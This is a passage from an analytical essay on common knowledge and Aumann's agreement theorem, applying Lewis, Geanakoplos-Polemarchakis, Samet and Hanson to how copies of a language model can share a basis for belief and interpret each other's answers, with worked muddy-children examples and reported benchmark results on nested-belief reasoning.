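People can share the "background information" in the fourth condition without having had the same experiences. Lewis describes a driver who has nearly always seen cars in the United States keep to the right. The driver infers that an oncoming driver has too, although the two may never have seen any of the same cars. Copies of a model don't need this inference for what they learned in training, but an instance also takes background information from its context. If A's operator has told A that Nora often breaks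 her promises, then "Nora said she would return" indicates less to A than to B, even though both run on the same weights.

The fourth condition therefore also requires each instance to have reason to believe that nothing in the other's context changes what *M* indicates. This requirement concerns evidence, although Lewis listed it alongside standards of reasoning.

### When a prompt is a basis

Suppose an operator wants instances A and B to have common knowledge of a code word, and writes "The code word is maple" in two separate prompts. Both instances now have reason to believe that the code word is "maple", but they have no basis for common knowledge of it, even if the prompts are identical. If *M* is "both prompts contain this sentence", it fails the first condition because neither instance has evidence about the other's prompt. If *M* is "A's prompt contains this sentence", it fails because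 B has no reason to believe it.

The operator can add a second sentence to each prompt: "The other instance has also been told the code word." A now has reason to believe that B has reason to believe that the word is "maple". But A has no reason to believe that B received the second sentence, so the chain stops at level 2. Each further sentence of this kind would add only one level, so no finite number of them would add all the levels.

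A message that refers to its own distribution avoids this problem:

> Both instances are receiving this whole message. You run on the same model. The code word is maple.

Let *M* be the state of affairs that the operator sent this message to both instances. If the message is credible, it gives each instance reason to believe *M*. An instance with reason to believe *M* thereby has reason to believe that the other received the message and has the same reason to believe *M*. *M* also indicates the code word to both. The message's second sentence gives each instance a reason to expect the other to interpret the message in the same way, which the fourth condition requires.

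A notice about who received a message is weak evidence that anyone else received it if users can insert text that looks like the operator's, or if the operator is known to test single instances with messages that claim to be shared. Each instance must find the message credible and be able to expect the other to find it credible too. An operator can help by adding that neither instance has been told anything else, since A could otherwise wonder whether B's prompt contains a warning to ignore such notices.

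Vromen's account of reasons reveals another difficulty. Suppose A's context also contains a delivery log showing that the message never reached B. The message is still a reason for A to believe that B knows the code word, but the log is a better reason to believe that B doesn't. A can therefore rely on B only if A's reasons for doing so outweigh any reasons to the contrary.

A basis can be a shared history instead of a statement. Lewis imagines two people who must meet every week. At first they make a new appointment each time, later one of them just says "See you here next week", and eventually they turn up without saying anything. By then their history of meetings has replaced the agreement as the basis. Two instances could rely on such a history only if it appeared in both their contexts and each had reason to believe that it did.

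### Why two levels can be enough

The fourth condition has to hold at every level, so an agent that checked the levels one by one would never finish. Cranefield, Srivathsan and Pitt (2024) found a way to avoid this endless check for software agents that reason with explicit rules, in *Inferring Lewisian Common Knowledge Using Theory of Mind Reasoning*.

Their agent keeps a model of its own percepts and beliefs. This model contains a second model of what "any fool" in the relevant group would perceive and believe, a phrase the researchers took from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The second model contains a third, of what any fool would think any other fool perceives and believes. The agent fills in these models by applying rules such as "believe what you perceive". *M* indicates *x* in a model if the agent can derive *x* from *M* using the rules in that model.

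The agent tests the fourth condition by comparing its model of any fool with the model nested inside it. Cranefield and colleagues proved that the condition holds at every level if the two models contain the same percepts, beliefs and rules, apart from the names of the models. The agent can repeat any derivation from the outer model line by line in the inner one, where the conclusion is one level deeper, so it doesn't have to build a third model or any beyond it. If the first three conditions also hold, the agent can infer that *x* is common knowledge.

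The researchers tried this on an argument from a treason trial in classical Athens. The prosecutor claimed that the fate of traitors was common knowledge because it was inscribed on a monument in the Agora, the main public square. *Engineering Social Order in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cranefield, 2024) lists the agent's rules. "Any fool" is any citizen in the Agora. People in the Agora perceive that they are there, which implies that they see the monument, and citizens believe public information on monuments. Another rule attributes the agent's rules to other citizens. The two nested models therefore match, and the agent infers that it is common knowledge that Hipparchus was a traitor.

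The rule that other citizens have the same rules supplies the shared standards, and the rules about the Agora supply the public basis. The test only compares two of the agent's own models, so it does not check either condition against the actual citizens. If some citizens in the Agora could not read, the agent could still pass the test and be wrong.

The models don't always match. In the story of the hidden microphones, Anne's model of Bill contains the father's words, but her model of Bill's model of Cath does not.

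In the code word example, A's model of B would contain the message and A's own ways of reasoning, and so would A's model of B's model of A. If the result carries over to language models, an instance could recognise that a prompt is public without following a long chain of "A has reason to believe that B has reason to believe". However, the proof covers only agents with explicit rules, and an instance cannot list everything that affects its own conclusions.

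### An obvious fact that is not common knowledge

Harvey Lederman argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* (2018) that even ideal reasoners looking at the same object may lack common knowledge of an obvious fact about it. In his example, two such reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show, where they can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage. The hosts show a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with another boat chosen at random. Each player has a button. If both press, each wins $1,000 if the new mast is taller and loses $100 if it is not. Anyone who presses alone loses $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall.

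Because nobody's sight is exact, the players can lack common knowledge of something that seems public between them, such as that the new mast is taller than 100 cm. Suppose the margin of error is 5 cm and this is itself public. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 295 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 290 cm tall to Roman. After forty such steps, they reach a possibility in which the mast looks only 100 cm tall to one of them, who would not know that it is taller than 100 cm. So the players do not have mutual knowledge of level 41 that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and therefore do not have common knowledge of it. With a smaller margin of error, the same argument would still work but take more steps.

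Roman does not know exactly how the mast looks to Columba. Better reasoning would not help, because both already reason perfectly and know that they do. Bozdag and Roy (2025) report in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* that, since most of what people see is inexact in this way, Lederman concludes that common knowledge is practically nonexistent.

Bozdag and Roy accept that the players lack common knowledge in this iterated sense, but argue that Lewis's account still explains why the fact is public. Their reply depends on the difference between considering something possible and having reason to believe it. Roman cannot rule out that the mast is 295 cm tall, but his evidence favours 300 cm. He has reason to believe that if the mast is 295 cm tall, then Columba has reason to believe that it is between 290 and 300 cm. To conclude that Columba has reason to believe this, he would need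 reason to believe that the mast is 295 cm tall, and he has none. He therefore cannot begin a chain of reasons to match the chain of possibilities that leads down to 100 cm.

The shared view of the stage can then be a basis in Lewis's sense. It gives both players reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, reason to believe that both have this reason, and so on at every level. Bozdag and Roy also construct a formal model to support the claim that this can hold even when iterated knowledge fails. They assume, rather than prove, that the view of the stage meets Lewis's conditions. The assumption is plausible for a mast three times as tall as the first one, but would be much less plausible for a mast of 103 cm, where the margin of error leaves each player unsure of the answer even before thinking about the other.

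The players hardly need the certainty that the reply gives up. A player who is confident that the mast is taller gains on average by pressing if the other presses with probability above 1/11, because a joint press earns $1,000 and a lone press costs $100. This supports Lederman's wider view that people can coordinate sensibly without common knowledge. In a doctoral thesis, also called *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman imagines two generals who have exchanged seventeen messages confirming a joint attack and still don't attack, and calls this absurd. *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes and Social Reasoning* (2021) responds to such doubts by defending common knowledge as an idealisation no worse than others that are useful in logic and economics.

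Two instances given the same text receive exactly the same characters, so inexact sight is not a problem for them, though it could be if they received photographs of the same scene from different cameras. But if there is even a small chance that the message about the code word failed to reach B, then A doesn't know that B knows the word, and iterated knowledge fails at the second level. A may still have good reason to believe that B received the message and that B has the same reason to believe this of A. A credible prompt can therefore be a basis in Lewis's sense even when it doesn't produce common knowledge in Aumann's sense.

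## Identical reasoners who exchange conclusions but not evidence

Suppose two agents reason in the same way from different evidence and tell each other only their conclusions. Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, they cannot go on disagreeing. They may still settle on an opinion that they would reject if they combined their evidence.

### The agreement theorem

Gita and Hugo consider the same states possible and agree on the probability of each state before either receives private evidence. This shared assignment is their common prior, *p*. Each then learns which cell of their own partition contains the actual state, and conditionalises on that cell by dropping the states outside it and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. An agent's posterior for an event *E* is the sum of the rescaled probabilities of the remaining states in *E*.

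Aumann's theorem states that if Gita and Hugo have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that her posterior for *E* is *g* and his is *h*, then *g* = *h*. Let *P* be the set of states reachable from the actual one by moving between states that Gita or Hugo cannot distinguish. The proof has four steps:

1. *P* consists of whole cells of Gita's partition, because it contains every state that she cannot distinguish from one already in it.
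2. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it equals *g* in each of these cells. *E* therefore makes up a share *g* of each cell's prior probability.
3. Adding up the cells gives *p*(*E* ∩ *P*) = *g* · *p*(*P*).
4. The same argument for Hugo gives *p*(*E* ∩ *P*) = *h* · *p*(*P*). Since *p*(*P*) is positive, *g* = *h*.

The common prior is part of the reasoning procedure because, together with conditionalising, it determines what an agent concludes from any evidence. Common knowledge of the posteriors is shared evidence. Gita and Hugo can get it by telling each other their opinions, if they trust each other.

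The theorem requires both a common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors. If Gita's prior for rain tomorrow is 0.3, Hugo's is 0.6 and neither has private evidence, they can tell each other these numbers and never revise them. If they share a prior but have not spoken, they can disagree even though each knows the other's posterior, as the nine-state example below shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if agents lack common knowledge that they both conditionalise, each can attribute a difference in their posteriors to the other's faulty updating.

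The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. This is controversial for people, but copies of a language model treat the same context alike, apart from random noise. The proof also requires them to treat it as if they were conditionalising on a prior, which their weights do not guarantee.

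The theorem also requires the opinions themselves to be common knowledge, not just the fact that they differ. Suppose only Hugo sees how a fair coin landed. It is common knowledge that Gita's probability for heads is 1/2 and that Hugo's is either 0 or 1, so it is common knowledge that they disagree. But Gita doesn't know Hugo's opinion, and will adopt it as soon as he states it. *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) describes a similar case.

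Two people with a common prior who care only about their average winnings cannot have common knowledge that both expect to profit from the same bet. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, explains why with the example of a stock offered for $50. The offer is evidence that the seller knows something that makes the stock worth less, so the buyer should lower their estimate of its value.

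### An exchange over nine states

When Gita and Hugo announce their posteriors, each may learn something and form a new posterior that the other doesn't know. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis studied what happens if two people keep announcing their latest posteriors in turn. In *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), the listener keeps only the states in their own cell in which the speaker would have announced the same number. To apply this rule, the listener has to know the speaker's prior and partition, but not which cell the speaker is in.

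Suppose there are nine equally likely states. Gita's partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and Hugo's is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}. They want to know the probability of *E* = {3, 4}, and the actual state is 1.

| Announcement | What the speaker would have said in other states | States left | Gita's possibilities | Hugo's possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
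| Gita: "1/3" | "0" in 7, 8 and 9 | 1 to 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Hugo: "1/2" | "0" in 5 and 6 | 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Gita: "1/3" | "1" in 4 | 1 to 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Hugo: "1/3" | Nothing different | 1 to 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Neither of the first two announcements surprises the listener. Gita's initial posterior is 1/3 in every state that Hugo considers possible, and Hugo's is 1/2 in every state that Gita considers possible, so each knows the other's posterior from the start. But this is not common knowledge, because Hugo cannot rule out state 4, where Gita would think he might say "0".

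The announcements work like the father's statement to the muddy children. They publicly rule out states 5 to 9, so in state 4 Gita would now be certain of *E*. Her first "1/3" did not change Hugo's posterior, but when she repeats it, he learns that the state is not 4 and lowers his posterior to 1/3.

The exchange has moved them further from the truth, since *E* is false in state 1 and their shared probability for it has risen from 2/9 to 1/3. In a seven-state example from Bonanno and Nehring, two scientists likewise move from 75% to 78% confidence in a false proposition. A common prior guarantees agreement in these cases, but evidence can still be misleading.

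Gita's posterior is 1/3, but she is certain that Hugo will say "1/2". This is a counterexample to Aaronson's claim that your expectation of the other person's next opinion should equal your own current opinion. The claim holds for a bystander who has heard only Gita's first announcement. Hugo would say "1/2" in four of the six remaining states and "0" in the other two, which averages 1/3. Gita can predict more than the bystander because her announcement did not reveal all her evidence.

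### When such an exchange is over

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that the exchange always ends in agreement if the number of states is finite. Aaronson explains that every informative announcement splits at least one cell, split cells never rejoin, and a finite set can be split only finitely many times. Once no further announcement could be informative, the opinions are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

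Someone who sees only a transcript cannot tell whether the agents have finished learning from each other's announcements. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct an exchange in which two rational agents announce probabilities of 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and then 3/4, 3/4. The agents seemed to agree at 1/4, but each repetition ruled out more states. In general, any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a rational exchange, provided that whenever one agent announces 0 or 1, the other immediately agrees.

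An exchange can be short if approximate agreement is enough. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two agents can probably agree to within *ε* about a quantity between 0 and 1 after exchanging on the order of 1/*ε*² bits, however much each of them knows.

In larger groups, agreement can depend on who hears the announcements. Bonanno and Nehring cite a result by Parikh and Krasucki that agents who report their opinions privately, one to another, may never agree, even under reasonable rules about who talks to whom. McKelvey and Page showed that agents must agree if a suitable summary of their opinions is public, even if the individual opinions are not. For example, if the average of everyone's posteriors is common knowledge, all the posteriors must be equal.

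### Agreement is not pooling

In the coin example at the start, instance A saw one fair coin and instance B saw another. Suppose the operator now asks each for the probability that the coins match. Each says "1/2" whether its own coin shows heads or tails, because the other coin is equally likely to show either. They would give this answer in all four states, so hearing it rules out none of them, however often they repeat it.

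A and B's agreement is common knowledge even before they speak. Their combined evidence would show whether the coins match, so the answer is distributed knowledge, and exchanging conclusions does not change that. Knowing how B reasons does not help A, since it only lets A predict B's answer, which would be the same whatever B had observed.

Lehrer and Samet's *Agreeing to agree* identifies when agents with a common prior can have common knowledge that their posteriors for an event coincide. There must be a set of states *F* in which it is common knowledge that the agents cannot tell whether the event occurred, and this must still be true once *F* itself is common knowledge. In the coin example, *F* is the set of all four states.

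Answers to a different question can reveal the same evidence. Suppose both coins show heads and the operator asks for the probability that both show heads. A says "1/2". B can infer that A saw heads, since A would otherwise have said "0", and B now answers "1". Aumann describes another exchange that has the same effect as pooling the evidence. Two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and the other gets tails, so they assign probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to heads on the next toss. Once they hear each other's number, both know how the two tosses landed and change to 1/2.

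Evidence stays hidden in the matching example because heads and tails lead to the same number. If each coin had a 51% chance of heads, A would say "0.51" after heads and "0.49" after tails, and B could tell which A had seen. But if the instances rounded to the nearest tenth, both answers would be "0.5", hiding the evidence again. Agents can therefore agree far more easily while holding different halves of a solution if they give rounded or yes-or-no answers than if they state exact probabilities. Later experiments test how well language models pool such halves.

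### Sharing a decision rule instead of a prior

Cave (1983) and Bacharach (1985) independently extended the theorem from probabilities to decisions of any kind. Bonanno and Nehring retell a story that Aumann attributed to Bacharach. Two detectives, Alice and Bob, trained at the same police school and would reach the same conclusion from the same clues. They investigate a murder separately. The night before they must decide, they meet and tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but not why. If these plans are common knowledge, Alice and Bob must be planning to arrest the same person.

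Let *D* be the rule they learned, which assigns a decision to every possible body of evidence. The argument requires *D* to be union consistent, which means that if *D* gives the same decision for two mutually exclusive pieces of evidence, it also gives that decision when the evidence is only that one of the two holds. This is known as the sure-thing principle. For example, if Alice would arrest the butler whether a bloodstain is type A, B, AB or O, she should arrest him without sending the stain to the laboratory.

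The proof follows Aumann's. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice will arrest *a* and Bob will arrest *b*, and let *P* again be the set of states reachable from the actual one.

1. *P* consists of whole cells of Alice's partition. These are mutually exclusive, and *D* gives "arrest *a*" for each of them.
2. Combining the cells one by one, union consistency gives *D*(*P*) = "arrest *a*".
3. The same argument for Bob's cells gives *D*(*P*) = "arrest *b*".
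4. Since *D* assigns only one decision to *P*, *a* and *b* are the same person.

Aumann's theorem is a special case, because probabilities are union consistent. If *E* has probability 1/3 given either of two mutually exclusive pieces of evidence, it also has probability 1/3 given only that one or the other holds.

Identical reasoners whose conclusions are common knowledge are therefore guaranteed to agree only if the rule they share is union consistent, and copies can share a rule that isn't.

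### A shared rule that allows open disagreement

Suppose there are four possible states, and instances A and B both follow the rule "answer when at most two possibilities remain; otherwise wait". The operator openly tells both that B will learn whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}, and that A will learn nothing. B will answer in either case, and A will wait. All this is common knowledge, so A learns nothing about the state from hearing that B decided to answer.

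The rule gives "answer" for both {1, 2} and {3, 4} but "wait" for their union, {1, 2, 3, 4}, so it is not union consistent. In the proof, *D*(*P*) is "wait", although B's decision is "answer" in every cell.

Such rules are common. If only Hugo has seen how a coin landed, he and Gita can apply the same standard to the question "Do you know how it landed?" and openly give different answers indefinitely. A model that declines to answer until it has narrowed down the options follows a similar rule. The disagreement would disappear if B reported the pair instead of only its decision to answer, because A would then have the same evidence.

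### Moses and Nachum's objection

In 1990 Moses and Nachum objected that the proof applies the rule to evidence an agent could never have. The set *P* may combine several of Alice's cells, but in every state she knows which cell she is in. Tarbush (2013) explains in *Agreeing on decisions* that assuming a shared rule raises the same problem, because Alice's rule must then cover Bob's cells, which are not possible evidence for her unless they match her own.

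We cannot always coherently imagine Alice with less evidence. Suppose that she knows the blood type in every state of *P*. "Alice knows the blood type" is then true throughout *P*, so if *P* were her evidence, she would know that she knows the blood type without knowing what it is. Moses and Nachum, as quoted by Bonanno and Nehring, write that combining such states of knowledge "simply does not result in a state of knowledge at all".

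Moses and Nachum also gave a counterexample with three suspects, whom we can call Adler, Brandt and Cole. Exactly one of them is guilty, and two detectives, Columbo and Maigret, follow the same rule:

- If you know who did it, indict that person.
- If you have cleared exactly one suspect, arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet.
- If you have cleared nobody, make no arrest.

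Columbo has cleared Cole and announces that he will arrest Adler. Maigret, who has no clues, can infer that Columbo has cleared either Brandt or Cole, which leaves four states:

| State | Culprit | Suspect whom Columbo has cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adler | Cole |
| 2 | Brandt | Cole |
| 3 | Adler | Brandt |
| 4 | Cole | Brandt |

Any of the three could still be guilty, so Maigret makes no arrest. It is now common knowledge that the detectives, who follow the same rule, will do different things.

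Whether their rule is union consistent depends on how we describe the evidence. If we describe it as sets of suspects, "Adler or Brandt" and "Adler or Cole" overlap because both include Adler. The rule never gives the same decision for two sets of suspects that do not overlap, so it is union consistent in this sense. But the four states also specify what Columbo knows, so {1, 2} and {3, 4} do not overlap. The rule gives "arrest Adler" for each pair but "no arrest" for all four states together, so it is not union consistent in the sense the proof needs.

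The theorem still holds mathematically, but the objection shows that the assumption is much stronger than the bloodstain example suggests. The assumption covers evidence about what the detectives know as well as evidence about the crime.

If all three suspects were equally likely at first, and Columbo was equally likely to clear either innocent suspect, then the four states are equally likely. Both detectives then give Adler a probability of 1/2, as Aumann's theorem requires. They still act differently because their rule counts the remaining suspects and ignores how likely each one is.

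### Samet's answer

Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*, explains why we cannot compare how much an agent knows in two states of a partition model. Suppose that in one state Alice knows the butler was at home, and in another she doesn't. In the second state, she knows that she doesn't know it, which is something she doesn't know in the first. She therefore knows something in each state that she doesn't know in the other, so neither is a state of less knowledge.

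Samet instead compares two agents in the same state. His principle is that if Bob knows Alice's decision, and knows that she knows at least as much as he does, then his decision is the same as hers. In Samet's version of the detective story, Bob and Alice investigate together until five o'clock, when Bob goes home and Alice carries on. Bob knows that with her additional evidence he would have made the same decision, so he adopts hers.

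This principle has no effect if neither detective knows that the other is at least as well informed. Samet therefore adds a third detective, E. P. Dummy, who trained at the same school but gets all his information from television. It is common knowledge that everyone else knows at least as much as he does. Samet requires that we can assign any such detective a decision in every state without violating the principle.

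To prove the theorem, suppose Dummy knows exactly what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. If their decisions are common knowledge, Dummy knows both, and he also knows that Alice and Bob are each at least as well informed as he is. By the principle, his decision must match both Alice's and Bob's, so theirs are the same. Dummy's evidence is *P*, the set that caused the earlier problem, but he is an agent who could actually have that evidence.

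The principle is still a substantial restriction on the shared rule. Maigret knows that Columbo is at least as well informed and intends to arrest Adler, so the principle would require Maigret to arrest Adler too, contrary to the rule they learned. This seems reasonable for an arrest, but much less so for the rule about answering. A knows that B is better informed and will answer, but this gives A no reason to answer a question whose answer A doesn't know. Samet's principle is much better suited to decisions about the case than to decisions that depend on how much the agent itself knows.

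Tarbush proposes a different repair, which adds counterfactual states where an agent imagines having less evidence than it does. The rule then applies only to evidence that is possible somewhere in the enlarged model. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, also offer a formulation that avoids the flaw.

### Agents who make computing errors

Aumann recognised that people who respect each other's opinions often keep disagreeing. One explanation he considered is that each suspects the other of systematic errors in calculating probabilities. It might seem that such people could still disagree purely because they have seen different evidence.

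Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, argues against this. His agents have a common prior but lack the computing power to conditionalise exactly. He shows that if they agree that their estimates meet certain easily computed consistency constraints, they can openly disagree about a quantity only if they also openly disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

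Suppose, to simplify, that it is common knowledge that Gita's probability for *E* is 0.7 and Hugo's is 0.4. Let *m* be the correct probability of *E* given only *P*, the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. If Gita had calculated perfectly, her posteriors across the cells of *P* would average *m*, so her average error is 0.7 − *m*. Hugo's is 0.4 − *m*. Whatever *m* is, their average errors differ by 0.3, as much as their opinions do. If each believes their own average error is zero, Gita must believe Hugo's is −0.3, and Hugo must believe Gita's is 0.3.

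An average error is averaged over states, so it does not depend on which state is actual. Hanson's agents also agree that one agent's estimate of it does not depend on the state. Private evidence about the state therefore cannot justify their disagreement about the average error, so Hanson concludes that their original disagreement is not fundamentally about information either.

Copies of a model can disagree in this way even though they share a function *f*. If *m* is 0.5, *f* could be 0.2 too high on average over the contexts A might have, and 0.1 too low over those B might have. Learning more about the actual state could change their opinions about *E*, but they would have to examine how *f* handles each kind of context to find out which copy had the larger average error.

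## How far one copy can rely on another's deduction

Language models, like Hanson's agents, sometimes miscalculate. If Anne and Bill are copies of one model, Anne can't assume that Bill will reach every conclusion that follows from what he sees, even if she knows exactly what he sees. How much she can learn from his silence depends on how often the model gets the relevant deduction right.

### Familiar puzzles and uneven views

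A model can solve the muddy children puzzle by remembering how the puzzle goes. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tried to separate this from working out what each agent knows. They call it pattern-based reasoning when a model recognises a variant of a familiar problem and applies the usual solution, and epistemic reasoning when it derives the answer from the observations, the announcement and the earlier answers.

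The researchers varied the story and who could see whom. Three stories were classics, including the muddy children and the wise men, and four were new. In one new story, gymnasts have a list showing whether each of the others has reached the final. In the symmetric puzzles, every agent saw everyone but itself. In the asymmetric ones, a random table determined who saw whom, and some agents could see themselves. There were 100 puzzles for each story and arrangement, 1,400 in all. The model always played one of ten agents and had to answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" in the first round in which that agent could work out its own state, because in later rounds the model could have copied its earlier answer from the prompt.

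A formula solves the symmetric puzzles. Suppose the announcement is that at least *b* children are muddy, and you see *m* muddy children, where *m* is at least *b*. If you are clean, those *m* children will say "yes" in round *m* − *b* + 1. If they don't, you are muddy. No such formula covers a random table, so you have to eliminate possible patterns of mud round by round.

Some of the nine models did no better on the ordinary muddy children puzzle than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Olmo 3 7B Instruct said "No" 99% of the time. Most of the others solved the symmetric puzzles with both classic and new stories, so they had not just memorised the wording. All of these stronger models did much worse on the asymmetric puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a reasoning version of Qwen 3 did poorly on those whatever the story, while GPT-5-nano did better with the classic stories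 and GPT-5 with the new ones. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the classic stories may have misled GPT-5.

The asymmetric puzzles are harder as well as less familiar, so the drop doesn't clearly prove pattern-matching. The prompt also asked for the answer before the explanation, which puts models that don't reason before answering at a disadvantage. But a copy that has to interpret another's silence should expect more failures when each agent sees a different part of the group.

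### Nested beliefs in models of late 2026

Newer models have a similar difficulty with a different task. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests four models on questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" A question's order is the number of names in it, so this one is third-order.

A question with many names can still be easy. If everybody openly watched somebody move the cake, that one public event settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on for any number of names. In an older test called Hi-ToM, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions required a separate event for each name. You and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that all do. When the models answered directly, they got the following percentages right:

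| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The four models averaged 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth with extended reasoning on. Twenty people, who could not reread the stories, scored 6.7% and 11.7%.

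The researchers then had the models read each story once and list who had observed each event and who knew about that observation. An ordinary program worked out the answers from these lists. With extended reasoning, this raised the averages to 83.2% and 85.8%. On a sample of 90 questions, the program was right 73.1% of the time with the models' lists and every time with error-free lists, so its errors in that sample came from mistakes in the models' lists.

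Some of the mistakes followed a pattern that a partner could learn to expect. When Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, got a fourth-order question wrong, its answer would have been right for a shorter chain of names 75% of the time.

How the operator asks the question can also greatly affect a model's accuracy. On one set of 900 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 34.0% of the time when it wrote its own answer and 92.4% of the time when it chose from seven options. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 30.0% when it chose from the options. To judge how likely Bill is to reach the right conclusion, Anne therefore needs to know both which model he runs on and how the operator questioned him.

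### Reasoning that the other copy has not seen

Smolin and Wilder measured how much random sampling affects the conclusions of instances that receive the same question. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease,
- whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and
- which of two groups in a social science experiment will have the higher average result.

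For each case, the model reasoned five separate times without being asked for a number. The researchers then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 probabilities per case.

The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance within a case that comes from differences between the stretches of reasoning, was typically around 0.5. At 0.5, the average squared difference between two answers is half as large when they follow the same reasoning as when they follow different reasoning.

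In the earlier notation, an instance starts with a context *c* and generates some reasoning *r*. Its answer is then

*y* = *f*(*c* + *r*, *ε*)

where *c* + *r* is the context with the reasoning added and *ε* is the noise in sampling the answer. B's reasoning is now part of B's context, and A has not seen it. It therefore works as private evidence, even though B has learned nothing new about the patient. In one branch, the model might dwell on the fact that the patient is 70 years old, and in another on the fact that he doesn't have diabetes. An ideal reasoner would give both facts their due weight either way, but a language model's answer can depend on which of them it happened to write about.

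Copy A can predict copy B's answer better after reading B's reasoning. If half the variance in B's answers comes from differences between branches of reasoning, reading B's reasoning halves the variance of A's prediction error. The remaining error comes from noise in sampling the answer.

Without B's reasoning, A can still roughly predict what B concluded by working through the same case. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled twenty stretches of reasoning per case and followed each with three questions about probability and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. They used the answers to one group of questions to predict the answers to the other. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same stretch of reasoning, but predictions based on a different stretch from the same case were usually still informative.

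B could also tell A its probability. For the best models in a larger test of nine, this number alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It was a much poorer summary for weak models.

Smolin and Wilder ran the branching experiments on only two models, neither among the most capable, and used questions that call for judgement. The share of variance due to reasoning could be quite different for a puzzle whose answer follows strictly from the evidence.

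### Two muddy children and an unreliable partner

Suppose Anne and Bill, two copies of a model, are both muddy, and their father has announced that at least one of them is. Anne sees that Bill is muddy and thinks she is equally likely to be muddy or clean. If Bill saw that Anne was clean, he would work out that he is muddy and say so with probability *q*. He never speaks without a valid reason.

If Bill says in round 1 that he is muddy, Anne knows that she is clean. If he says nothing, she cannot be sure. He is certain to stay silent if she is muddy, and silent with probability 1 − *q* if she is clean. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Anne is muddy is now

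*P* = (1/2) / [1/2 + (1/2)(1 − *q*)] = 1/(2 − *q*).

Anne's probability is 0.91 when *q* = 0.9, but only 0.67 when *q* = 0.5. It is 1 if Bill reasons perfectly (*q* = 1) and one half if he always stays silent.

If the father asks Bill again before Anne answers, a second silence may raise her confidence further. How far depends on whether Bill starts afresh. If his two attempts fail independently, he misses the conclusion twice with probability (1 − *q*)². But if his first attempt is still in his context, he may simply repeat the mistake. With a correlation *ρ* between the two attempts, he fails both times with probability (1 − *q*)² + *ρq*(1 − *q*). The probability that Anne is muddy is then:

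| *q* | After one silence | After two, independent attempts | After two, *ρ* = 0.5 | After two, *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Anne would therefore usually learn more if the father gave Bill's evidence to a new copy than if he asked Bill twice.

### Adding a third muddy child

Now suppose that Cath is muddy too and is another copy. If Anne is clean, Bill should infer from Cath's silence in round 1 that he is muddy, and say so in round 2.

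But Bill is in the position Anne was in before. Cath might have missed the conclusion, so her silence makes him only 1/(2 − *q*) confident that he is muddy. If he speaks only when he is certain, he will say nothing in round 2 whether Anne is muddy or clean, so she learns nothing from his silence. If he speaks when he is at least 90% confident, he may speak if *q* is 0.9 but never if *q* is 0.5. Even a small doubt about the first deduction can therefore prevent the next one if the children are cautious enough.

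Suppose they are willing to speak at the confidence they have. Bill has to work out what Cath would have done if he were clean, and then draw a conclusion from what she did. If Anne is clean and each step succeeds independently with probability *q*, Bill speaks in round 2 with probability *q*². After round 2, Anne would be 1/(2 − *q*²) confident that she is muddy if she relied on Bill's silence alone. But Cath is in the same position as Bill, so Anne can also use Cath's silence. If the two fail independently, the probability that Anne is muddy is 1/[1 + (1 − *q*²)²]. If they always fail together, Cath's silence gives Anne no further evidence.

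| *q* | Two children | Three, Bill and Cath fail independently | Three, they fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

With fairly reliable copies, the extra partner more than makes up for the longer deduction, but only if the partners' failures are independent.

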